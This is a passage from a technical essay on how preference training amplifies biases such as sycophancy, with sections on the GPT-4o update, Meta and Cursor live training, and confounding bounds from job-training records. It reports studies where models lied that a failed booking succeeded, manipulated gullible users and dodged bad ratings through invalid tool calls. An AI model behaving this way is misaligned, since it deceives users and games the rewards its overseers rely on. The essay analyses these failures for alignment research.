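If the reference policy writes two equally good answers equally often, and the confounder gives one of them a shift of $b = 0.7$, that answer wins 67% of comparisons in the log. It would win 50% under random assignment. At $\beta = 0.1$, both DPO and online RLHF multiply its odds by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, so the trained model writes it 99.9% of the time. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the reward model adds the same 0.7 each time the favored answer appears.

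A larger $\beta$ reduces the distortion, to 67% at $\beta = 1$, but it weakens the effect of real differences in quality by the same factor. The coverage theorems do not help either, because they measure error against whatever reward governs the labels, which here is $r + b$. Kim, Yun and colleagues state that if the judge is not exact, on-policy DPO converges to the judge's preferences. In that case, better coverage makes the model reach the wrong optimum sooner.

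Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for this kind of amplification. Suppose the reference policy shows some behavior in a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ over answers with the behavior and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Training changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

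The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the reference policy almost never or almost always shows the behavior, so training changes such a policy less. The change can still be large if $\beta$ is low. In the example above, even if the reference policy wrote the favored answer only one time in a thousand, the trained model would write it 52% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that selecting among sampled answers can amplify a bias without any training. If a service draws ten answers from the original 50–50 model and keeps the one with the highest score, it shows the favored answer 99.9% of the time, however small $b$ is.

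DPO and online RLHF can reach different policies when the ideal conditions fail. Shi and colleagues prove that online RLHF does at least as well when the policy is too limited to represent the best solution, and that DPO does at least as well when the reward model is too limited instead. With finite data, a separate reward model can also learn faster. In a task they constructed where only $k$ of $d$ features matter, the error falls as $d/n$ for DPO but as $(k\log d)/n$ for a reward model fitted to use only a few features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times larger by these rates. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a case in which the best RLHF policy doesn't minimize the DPO loss, because DPO can lower its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser beyond the true difference in reward.

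None of these differences favors a less biased policy. A reward model too simple to capture accuracy may still capture length or warmth, and one that learns quickly from a few features will also quickly learn a spurious feature that predicts the labels.

### Rounds of training that strengthen a bias

Many developers train in rounds, generating and labeling new answers with the latest model each time. If every round uses the original reference policy and the same reward model, the optimum stays where it was. But some methods replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in some of their runs. Kim, Yun and colleagues show what happens if each round then solves its objective exactly with the same reward. After $K$ rounds the policy is

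$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a shift of 0.7 and a cautious $\beta = 1$, the model gives the favored of two equally good answers 67% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 97% after five. Subtracting the reward that earlier rounds built into the model stops the bias from accumulating, but the bias from the first round remains.

Experiments have found a related drift toward commonly preferred features. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons that GPT-4 had labeled. They then continued training for four rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts. In iterative DPO, an outside reward model labeled the new answers. In SPA, another method, the model labeled them itself, using the reward implied by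 changes in the probabilities it assigned to answers.

To track the drift, they asked GPT-4o to name the most prominent features of each answer, such as clarity, vividness or format. With both methods, the mix of features moved further and further from that of the initial DPO model. Average answer length rose from 1,409 characters after the initial DPO training to 1,709 with iterative DPO and 2,412 with SPA. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval also rose, from 9.9% to 13.1% with iterative DPO and 14.2% with SPA, so a developer who looked only at this score would have seen steady progress and missed the drift.

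Scores for harmlessness and honesty fell over the same rounds. These scores measure how often the model's implied reward agrees with human choices between two given answers, so the drop does not directly show that the models wrote more harmful or dishonest text. Tang and colleagues' online policies also classified stored pairs poorly, yet they wrote better answers. The longer answers and the changing mix of features are more direct evidence of drift.

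Kim, Yoon and colleagues' remedy, preference feature preservation (PFP), keeps the mix of features constant. GPT-4o first infers which features decided each choice in the starting data. A classifier then assigns features to every new prompt, with the assignments adjusted so that each feature's overall share matches its share in the starting data. PFP adds the assigned features to the system prompt to guide the model's answer. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters and the AlpacaEval win rate was 15.2%. Harmlessness rose from 0.47 to 0.73 and honesty from 0.63 to 0.81.

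PFP stops later rounds from strengthening a preference, but it treats the starting data as the standard. If a hidden confounder made warmth seem more popular in that data than it was, PFP would preserve that overestimate.

### Stored or fresh answers, old or fresh labels

He and colleagues distinguish the source of the answers from the source of the labels. "Online" usually describes only the answers. Separating the two gives four ways to train. In the table, fresh labels are new human judgments of the answers used in training. Old labels are those already in the log, whether the model learns from them directly or through a reward model.

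| Answers | Human labels | Example | Poor coverage | Hidden confounding | Rater bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Old | DPO on a log | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Fresh | Old | Online RLHF with a reward model trained on the log | Partly removed | Remains | Remains |
| Stored | Fresh | New raters judge the logged answers | Remains | Removed if chance decides who judges what | Remains |
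| Fresh | Fresh | New raters judge the model's current answers | Largely removed | Removed if chance decides who judges what | Remains |

In the log where warmth appeared to raise approval, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ produced a model that was warm about 99% of the time, although warmth had no effect on approval. Online RLHF would do the same, since its reward model would learn the same false advantage for warmth. If randomly chosen users judged the stored answers again, with no new answers generated, both tones would get 65% approval, and training on those judgments would not change the model's tone.

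Collecting new labels does not remove the confounding if the service collects them in the same way. Suppose the model writes new answers and users rate them immediately, but the unlogged style setting still sends warm answers to easily pleased users. The new ratings would favor warmth just as the old ones did. The developer has to assign answers at random or record everything that influenced the assignment. Every rater also has to rate the answer they receive, because selective rating can bias the results even when answers are assigned at random.

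When two features always occur together in a preference log, a developer needs new answers to separate their effects. If every warm answer in the log is also accurate, having new raters judge the same answers cannot show which property matters. A model in training will sometimes write a warm answer that is wrong, and raters can reject it if the developer collects new labels. A reward model trained only on the old labels has to extrapolate a score for that answer, so generating new answers without labeling them only partly solves the coverage problem.

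Rater bias remains in all four combinations, because even random assignment only measures raters' unwanted preferences accurately and does not remove them. To reduce the bias, the developer has to change the instructions to raters, choose different raters, or correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a reward correction for agreement with users' false beliefs. It subtracts just enough reward from answers that agree to keep training from making such agreement more common than in the original model.

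Developers usually reuse old labels to save money, but they may need far fewer labels if they collect fresh ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a Google DeepMind system that updates both the reward model and the language model as new choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold advantage at a million labels. The system also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons, so not all of the reduction in labels comes from using fresh ones.

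A developer can also use fresh labels for only part of the data. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a small random experiment to correct a model trained on a large log. Live users can supply many more labels, but they choose which answers to rate, and the service may have tailored those answers to them.

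## ChatGPT's thumbs-up data and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published two accounts of the episode, but neither includes the ratings or a test of each change to the training, so outsiders can tell roughly what OpenAI did but not which change caused the flattery.

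### OpenAI's explanation

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second and more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weights on these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

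OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test against the old version. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

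OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to offer an optional early-testing phase for some updates and to give hands-on testing more weight.

### What outsiders can establish

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. After the launch, OpenAI's staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That conclusion agrees with the published accounts,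 but it also comes from inside the company.

The investigation also found that the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was one of the versions chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before. But the first account describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI ordinarily trains its models, so the April reward may have extended an existing practice.

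OpenAI's explanation also leaves open whether the ratings rewarded flattery or merely diluted a reward that discouraged it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on the thumbs reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that flatters half the time, training on the primary reward alone reduces flattery to 12% of answers. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer scores $-0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05$ higher overall, and the share rises to 62%. If the thumbs labels are shuffled at random, so that the second reward no longer favors flattery, the plain answer scores 0.1 higher and the share is 27%. In this example, dilution accounts for the increase from 12% to 27%, and the ratings account for the rest. OpenAI could separate the two effects by retraining HH with shuffled labels.

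A primary reward may also discourage unwanted behavior less than its developer expects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out answers that undermine a user's judgment, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way did not substantially lower or raise the share that undermined the user's judgment.

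### Evidence for rater bias

If users liked being flattered, the fault was rater bias, and the A/B test supports this explanation. Such tests normally assign versions at random, so differences between users would not explain the preference for HH. The rate at which users return daily also doesn't depend on who clicks a thumb. But the test compared whole models, so users may have liked HH for other improvements and tolerated the flattery. As for OpenAI's intent, former safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behavior contradicted the company's Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy.

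Meta ran a more informative experiment, comparing models that differed only in the weight placed on user reactions during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would react with a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

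| Weight on heart reward | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because Meta assigned the versions at random, the 28% increase is an effect of the training. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker, because its p-value of 0.034 assumes that prompts are independent, although one user can send many.

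Users often gave hearts as they ended a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a prompt was unclear. But goodbyes can explain little of the gain, because even if the word itself doubled the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of responses would raise the heart rate by only about 2%.

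Shorter conversations might explain more of the rise in hearts per response. Both heart-trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. Suppose users give one heart per hundred conversations. If the average conversation shrinks from ten responses to eight, the rate per response rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, a 25% increase, even though users give no more hearts than before. Counting hearts per user would show whether this happened.

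### Who clicks, and what the model remembers

In Meta's data, only about one response in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million responses. Counting a missing rating as zero avoids the distortion from dropping everyone who didn't rate. But the reward model is then trained to predict what prompts people to click, which may differ from what satisfies them. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

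Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn from separate ratings instead of pairs. The model trained on separate ratings ranked answers only about 3% less accurately than one trained on pairs. They made the separate ratings by deleting a random answer from each pair in an Anthropic dataset. Nobody had chosen whether to rate, so the test measures the effect of losing the pairs but not of selective rating.

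Sharma and colleagues found a pattern in real ratings that resembles a preference for flattery. They classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. People who seek validation may steer a chatbot toward it and also be easier to please, which would produce the same association.

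The mix of people who rate can also change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models fail less often at basic tasks, fewer people click to report a failure, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. A developer might then see more praise for emotional answers even if users' preferences haven't changed.

Memory is another possible hidden confounder, and there is good evidence that it affects the answers. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave the conversations or memory profiles to five models and asked for personal advice. With a memory profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after a synthetic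 conversation unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from having any long context. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems increase sycophancy more than plain chat history, and that extracting memories contributes substantially to the increase.

These studies did not test whether the remembered traits also make people more generous with their ratings. OpenAI has not said whether its reward training used the remembered text along with each rated answer. If it did, memory was not a hidden confounder. The explanations for the GPT-4o update could all be correct, but a developer with access to the data could estimate how much each contributed.

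| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users like flattery | Give random users a flattering or plain version of the same answer and get a rating from everyone | The flattering version scores higher |
| Flattery changes who rates | Ask a random sample for ratings, including people who did not click | Flattery's lead is smaller than in the clicked ratings |
| Unlogged memory | Add the remembered text to the records and compare answers given to users with similar memories | Flattery's lead shrinks |
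| Diluted primary reward | Retrain with shuffled thumbs labels | Flattery still increases |

### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation that training on user ratings can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama 3 8B. In each round, it talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers, and the researchers applied KTO to the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Each round therefore used newly generated answers and ratings.

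Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to claim a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the failure. It also learned to endorse extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice instead. They gave the model a profile of each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, that hinted at whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others good advice. The result did not depend on the profiles describing people as gullible.

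Suppose gullible users rate a response one point higher when it encourages a harmful habit, and all other users rate it one point lower. If 2% of users are gullible, encouraging everybody changes the average rating by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, so a model that cannot tell users apart learns not to encourage the habit. If the model can recognize the gullible users, it can raise its average rating by 0.02 by encouraging only them.

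This complicates the remedy of logging the user's profile, because a model that sees the profile and trains on that user's ratings can also exploit the profile. Doing so is harder when other people judge the answer. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its paid annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Safety data did little to reduce it in the therapy model, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A filter that removed conversations GPT-4o-mini judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When only 2% of users were gullible, the therapy model scored the same on the public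 tests as before training, so standard tests can miss this kind of targeting.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, whose ratings they designed to reward harmful answers. Their experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common they are. Later evidence from Claude and Meta AI makes it more plausible that real users reward harmful answers, because users gave high ratings to some potentially harmful conversations and more hearts to a warmer chatbot. Neither study tested whether training had taught a model to treat vulnerable users differently.

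### A model that influences its own preference data

Even unbiased raters can strengthen a bias if the model's good answers all share it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not. They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the best and worst answer to each prompt as a training pair.

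In 41% of pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned the opposite preference, favoring the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs.

Training with PPO or DPO raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 sampled answers raised it from 20% to 60%. This selection also amplified all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues tested, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation. When they made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias did not grow.

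This is a severe case of poor overlap. The model wrote almost no good answers without the bias, so even a better reward model would have had almost none to select. Four outside reward models that preferred answers without "AI" still made the word more common when they chose among the model's answers. In a version without the "can you" trigger, 45% of answers were biased. If a biased answer always beat an unbiased one, choosing the best of four would give a biased answer $1 - 0.55^4$, or about 91%, of the time. The measured rate was 82% with four answers and 97% with 16.

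The contaminated preferences can also affect other models. Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for two models that lacked the built-in link between quality and bias. After PPO, mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. In a separate test, mixing 5% biased pairs into ordinary preference data was enough for a reward model to amplify the bias.

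The remedies that reduced the bias also lost much of the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to resist such shortcuts, InfoRM and RRM, limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but models trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. A third method, WARM, achieved a win rate above 90%, but the bias appeared in 100% of answers.

Collecting new rankings from the latest model did not solve the problem either. By the fifth round, both the bias and quality were growing much more slowly. Most new pairs had "AI" in both answers, so they diluted the imbalance without giving the reward model examples of good answers that lacked the word. Someone would have to write such answers or edit the bias out of existing ones, which requires knowing what the bias is. The researchers' detector for unknown biases wrongly flagged 56% of the prompts that had no trigger.

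Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A weaker link still raised the bias from 11% to 33% with 16 samples. So if a chatbot's warmer answers were also somewhat better, honest ratings of quality could make it even warmer.

### Live training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, continuously trains on users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours in which the company releases a new version, collects reactions to it and uses them for the next training step.

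They illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same number of requests, that is $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$ times as many accepted suggestions. The main gain was therefore fewer interruptions, not more accepted code.

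Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. Here the model's own behavior affected which examples were rated. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

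Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward. Its engineers concede that live training makes such exploits more likely, but argue that users notice them, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

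That argument works best when failure annoys the user. A programmer soon notices missing edits and often notices faulty code because it stops working, but a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain about it.

### What fresh feedback repairs

Fresh ratings can correct poor coverage, and they can remove hidden confounding if users are shown answers at random and all of them rate, but they do not change what users like. In OpenAI's A/B test, fresh reactions to the new model, HH, were favorable. Expert testers had noticed a problem before the launch, and public complaints confirmed it afterward. Users and experts still disagreed over GPT-5, a less validating model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer than GPT-4o, while some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

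Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with harms that users come to recognize. Sharma and colleagues found that approval was below average in conversations where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they regretted a message Claude had drafted for them. But approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs that Claude encouraged, and most of those users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

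## Job-training records and bounds on hidden confounding

The evidence on ChatGPT's ratings does not show how strongly a hidden confounder distorted them. When a confounder can't be measured, analysts can use sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on the confounder's strength and calculates the range of results possible within that limit. The range is only as credible as the assumed limit. A US study of job training offers a partial check on that limit, because a lottery decided who could enter the program but the winners chose whether to attend.

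### A lottery for eligibility

The National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study evaluated training services for disadvantaged adults. It assigned eligibility at random and tracked applicants' earnings for the next 30 months. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the records of 9,223 applicants.

| Lottery result | Took part | Did not take part | Total |
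|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 4,015 | 2,118 | 6,133 |
| Not eligible | 43 | 3,047 | 3,090 |

About 23% of applicants did not follow their lottery assignment, and most of these were winners who did not attend the training. Those who attended may have been keener to find work, or had fewer problems with childcare, health or transport. Any of these differences could also have raised their later earnings, so a comparison of participants with non-participants is confounded.

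Comparing lottery winners with losers gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of being offered training. Since hardly any losers received training, their earnings are a good guide to what applicants earn without it. But the lottery cannot show what the 2,118 winners who didn't take the training would have earned with it, which a planner deciding whom to train needs to know.

### The marginal sensitivity model

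Jin and colleagues use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the share of people with recorded facts $x$ who take part, and let $e(x,u)$ be the share among those who also have the hidden trait $u$. The model assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of taking part by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

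At $\Lambda = 1$ the trait has no influence on participation, so there is no hidden confounding. In the JTPA records, 44% of applicants took part. For a group with that average rate, $\Lambda = 2.5$ would allow participation to be as low as 24% among people with some hidden traits and as high as 66% among others. The model sets no limit on how strongly the trait affects earnings.

Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares two people who have the same recorded facts but different hidden traits, and limits the ratio of their odds to $\Gamma$. Tan's model compares each person with the average for the group. If Rosenbaum's limit holds, Tan's holds with $\Lambda = \Gamma$. Tan's limit guarantees Rosenbaum's only with $\Gamma = \Lambda^2$, because one person can be above the average by a factor of $\Lambda$ and the other below it by the same factor. So $\Gamma = 4$ can describe the same situation as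 $\Lambda = 2$.

### Bounds for a yes-or-no outcome

Take people with the same recorded facts, and let $p$ be the share of participants who later have a job. (In a feedback log, $p$ would be the approval rate among people who received a certain kind of answer.) Let $q$ be the share of non-participants who would have had a job if they had taken the training. The records do not contain $q$, but Bayes' rule links the two groups:

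$$\frac{P(u\mid \text{participant})}{P(u\mid \text{non-participant})} = \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}$$

The right side is the ratio that the model limits. Each hidden trait is therefore at most $\Lambda$ times as common among non-participants as among participants, and at least $1/\Lambda$ times as common. The model also assumes that $u$ captures all the confounding, so people with the same trait would do equally well with training whichever group they are in. It follows that $q$ lies between $p/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda p$. The same reasoning applies to the people who would not find a job, so $1-q$ lies between $(1-p)/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda(1-p)$. Together these limits give

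$$\max\!\Big(\frac{p}{\Lambda},\; 1-\Lambda(1-p)\Big) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min\!\Big(\Lambda p,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\Big)$$

Narrowing this range requires a further assumption, because the hidden trait might be exactly whether the person would find a job with training.

Suppose 44% of people take part in a training program, and 60% of participants and 50% of non-participants later have a job. At $\Lambda = 2$, between 30% and 80% of the non-participants would have had a job with training. If everyone were trained, the overall employment rate would therefore be between 0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 30% = 43% and 0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 80% = 71%. If nobody were trained, the same calculation gives 39% to 61%. The effect of training is then between 43 − 61 = −18 points and 71 − 39 = +32 points.

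| Assumed $\Lambda$ | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 points | +10 points |
| 1.25 | 0 | +19 |
| 2 | −18 | +32 |
| 2.5 | −23 | +37 |
| 4.5 | −33 | +45 |

The ten-point advantage stops being certain at $\Lambda = 1.25$. A hidden trait could account for all of it by lowering the chance of taking part from 44% to 39% for some people and raising it to 50% for others. This worst case assumes that the trait exactly predicts who would find work. Most real traits predict employment less well, so they would have to influence participation more to produce the same error.

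For earnings, the worst case is the lowest average that non-participants might have earned with training. An analyst computes it by weighting the lowest-earning participants by $\Lambda$ and the others by $1/\Lambda$. The lower group is a share $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the participants, which makes the weights average to one. At $\Lambda = 4$, the lowest-earning fifth have a weight of 4 and everyone else has a weight of $1/4$.

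### Using the lottery to choose Λ

The records of who took part and what they earned cannot determine $\Lambda$, so Jin and colleagues used the lottery as a benchmark. If eligibility affected earnings only through participation, it can serve as an instrument and give bounds on the effect of training without assuming any $\Lambda$, although these bounds are wide. Jin and colleagues raised $\Lambda$ until the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than the lottery's for 80% of applicants. This required $\Lambda = 2.5$ for the effect of training, and $\Lambda = 4.5$ when they compared lower bounds on earnings with training and on earnings without it.

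Both numbers mark the point where the sensitivity model becomes about as cautious as the lottery bounds. They don't measure how strong the confounding was, since the same confounder in the same records produced both, and a target other than 80% would have produced different numbers. The comparison for earnings with training determined the higher number, probably because about a third of the lottery winners never trained. The lottery's lower bound has to use the worst case for what they would have earned with training.

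Most records come without a lottery. A common alternative, which Hsu and Small described in 2013, is to leave out one recorded fact at a time and see how much the odds of treatment change. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives an example in which smoking influences a treatment decision more than any other recorded fact and changes the odds by a factor of 3. An analyst who believes that no unrecorded fact matters more than smoking can set $\Lambda = 3$. The method is least reliable when the records omit most of what matters, because the recorded facts then have little influence and the method yields a small $\Lambda$ even though the hidden confounding may be strong.

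### Choosing a policy for the worst case

A planner who accepts some value of $\Lambda$ still has to decide whom to train. In 2018, Kallus and Zhou proposed choosing the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as the one already in use. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{P}(\Lambda)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi) - Y(\pi_0)\big]$$

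where $Y(\pi)$ is the outcome under policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{P}(\Lambda)$ contains every explanation $Q$ that fits the records and respects the limit. This is called a max-min problem.

A planner who keeps the baseline policy gets an improvement of exactly zero under every explanation, so the best guaranteed improvement is never below zero. If the possible effects for a group range from negative to positive, any change to that group's treatment could do harm, so the max-min policy leaves it unchanged. This applies to more groups as $\Lambda$ grows, and eventually the policy is the same as the baseline.

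In the employment example, a planner would keep the baseline at any $\Lambda$ above 1.25. Two planners using the same rule and the same data would therefore make opposite decisions if one currently trains nobody and the other trains everybody, because each would continue their current policy. At a large $\Lambda$, the choice of baseline affects the decision more than the records do.

Other decision rules lead to different decisions under the same bounds. A planner could compare the worst possible outcome of each option. At $\Lambda = 2$, the employment rate is at least 43% if everyone trains and at least 39% if nobody does, so the planner would train everyone. A planner could also minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best decision in hindsight. With the effect of training between −18 and +32 percentage points, the planner would then train a random 64% of people,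 since 32/(32+18) = 0.64.

Jin and colleagues compared the first two rules in a simulation with a true $\Lambda$ of about 4.5. A method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The max-min improvement rule, with no treatment as the baseline, gave better average outcomes than the worst-outcome rule when the assumed $\Lambda$ was below the true value, and worse ones when it was above. Its best result came at an assumed $\Lambda$ of about 2.7, so assuming the correct $\Lambda$ does not necessarily give the best average outcome. Kallus and Zhou's method, which uses a looser bound, reduced treatment much more sharply as the assumed $\Lambda$ rose.

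### What the job-training records recommended

For the JTPA applicants, Jin and colleagues subtracted $1,216, the average cost of services, from each participant's earnings. They considered simple rules for assigning training, with one threshold for education and one for previous earnings. When they assumed no confounding, the best rule assigned training to nearly everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, the rules became more selective and favored applicants with more education but lower previous earnings.

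The earnings that any fixed rule can guarantee never rise with $\Lambda$, because a larger $\Lambda$ allows every explanation that a smaller one did. Jin and colleagues need no bounds to value letting applicants choose for themselves. They treat this as the arrangement that produced the records, so they can take its value from the applicants' actual earnings.

They then added this third option to the worst-outcome rule. At $\Lambda = 1$, the policy required 93.5% of applicants to train, excluded the other 6.5%, and had a higher estimated value than free choice. At $\Lambda = 1.5$ it let 98.5% choose, and at $\Lambda = 3$ and above it let more than 99.6% choose. Its guaranteed value was then close to that of letting everyone choose. Requiring people to train is justified only if training would help even those who now decline it, and a modest amount of possible confounding was enough to put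 that in doubt.

The actual earnings don't quite reflect free choice, however, because the lottery excluded a third of the applicants. If everyone had been eligible, about 65% would probably have taken part instead of 44%. Average earnings among the lottery winners would better estimate earnings when people can choose.

A larger $\Lambda$ can also lead to more treatment. Jin and colleagues studied Head Start, a US preschool program for low-income families, where the alternatives were another preschool or none. The policy estimated without allowing for confounding assigned 1.2% of children to Head Start, mostly healthier ones from higher-income families. Under the worst-outcome rule, the share was 5.1% for $\Lambda$ from 1.5 to 3 and 7.6% for $\Lambda$ from 3.5 to 4. These children came from lower-income families, and their mothers had low scores on an aptitude test.

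### When one episode contains many decisions

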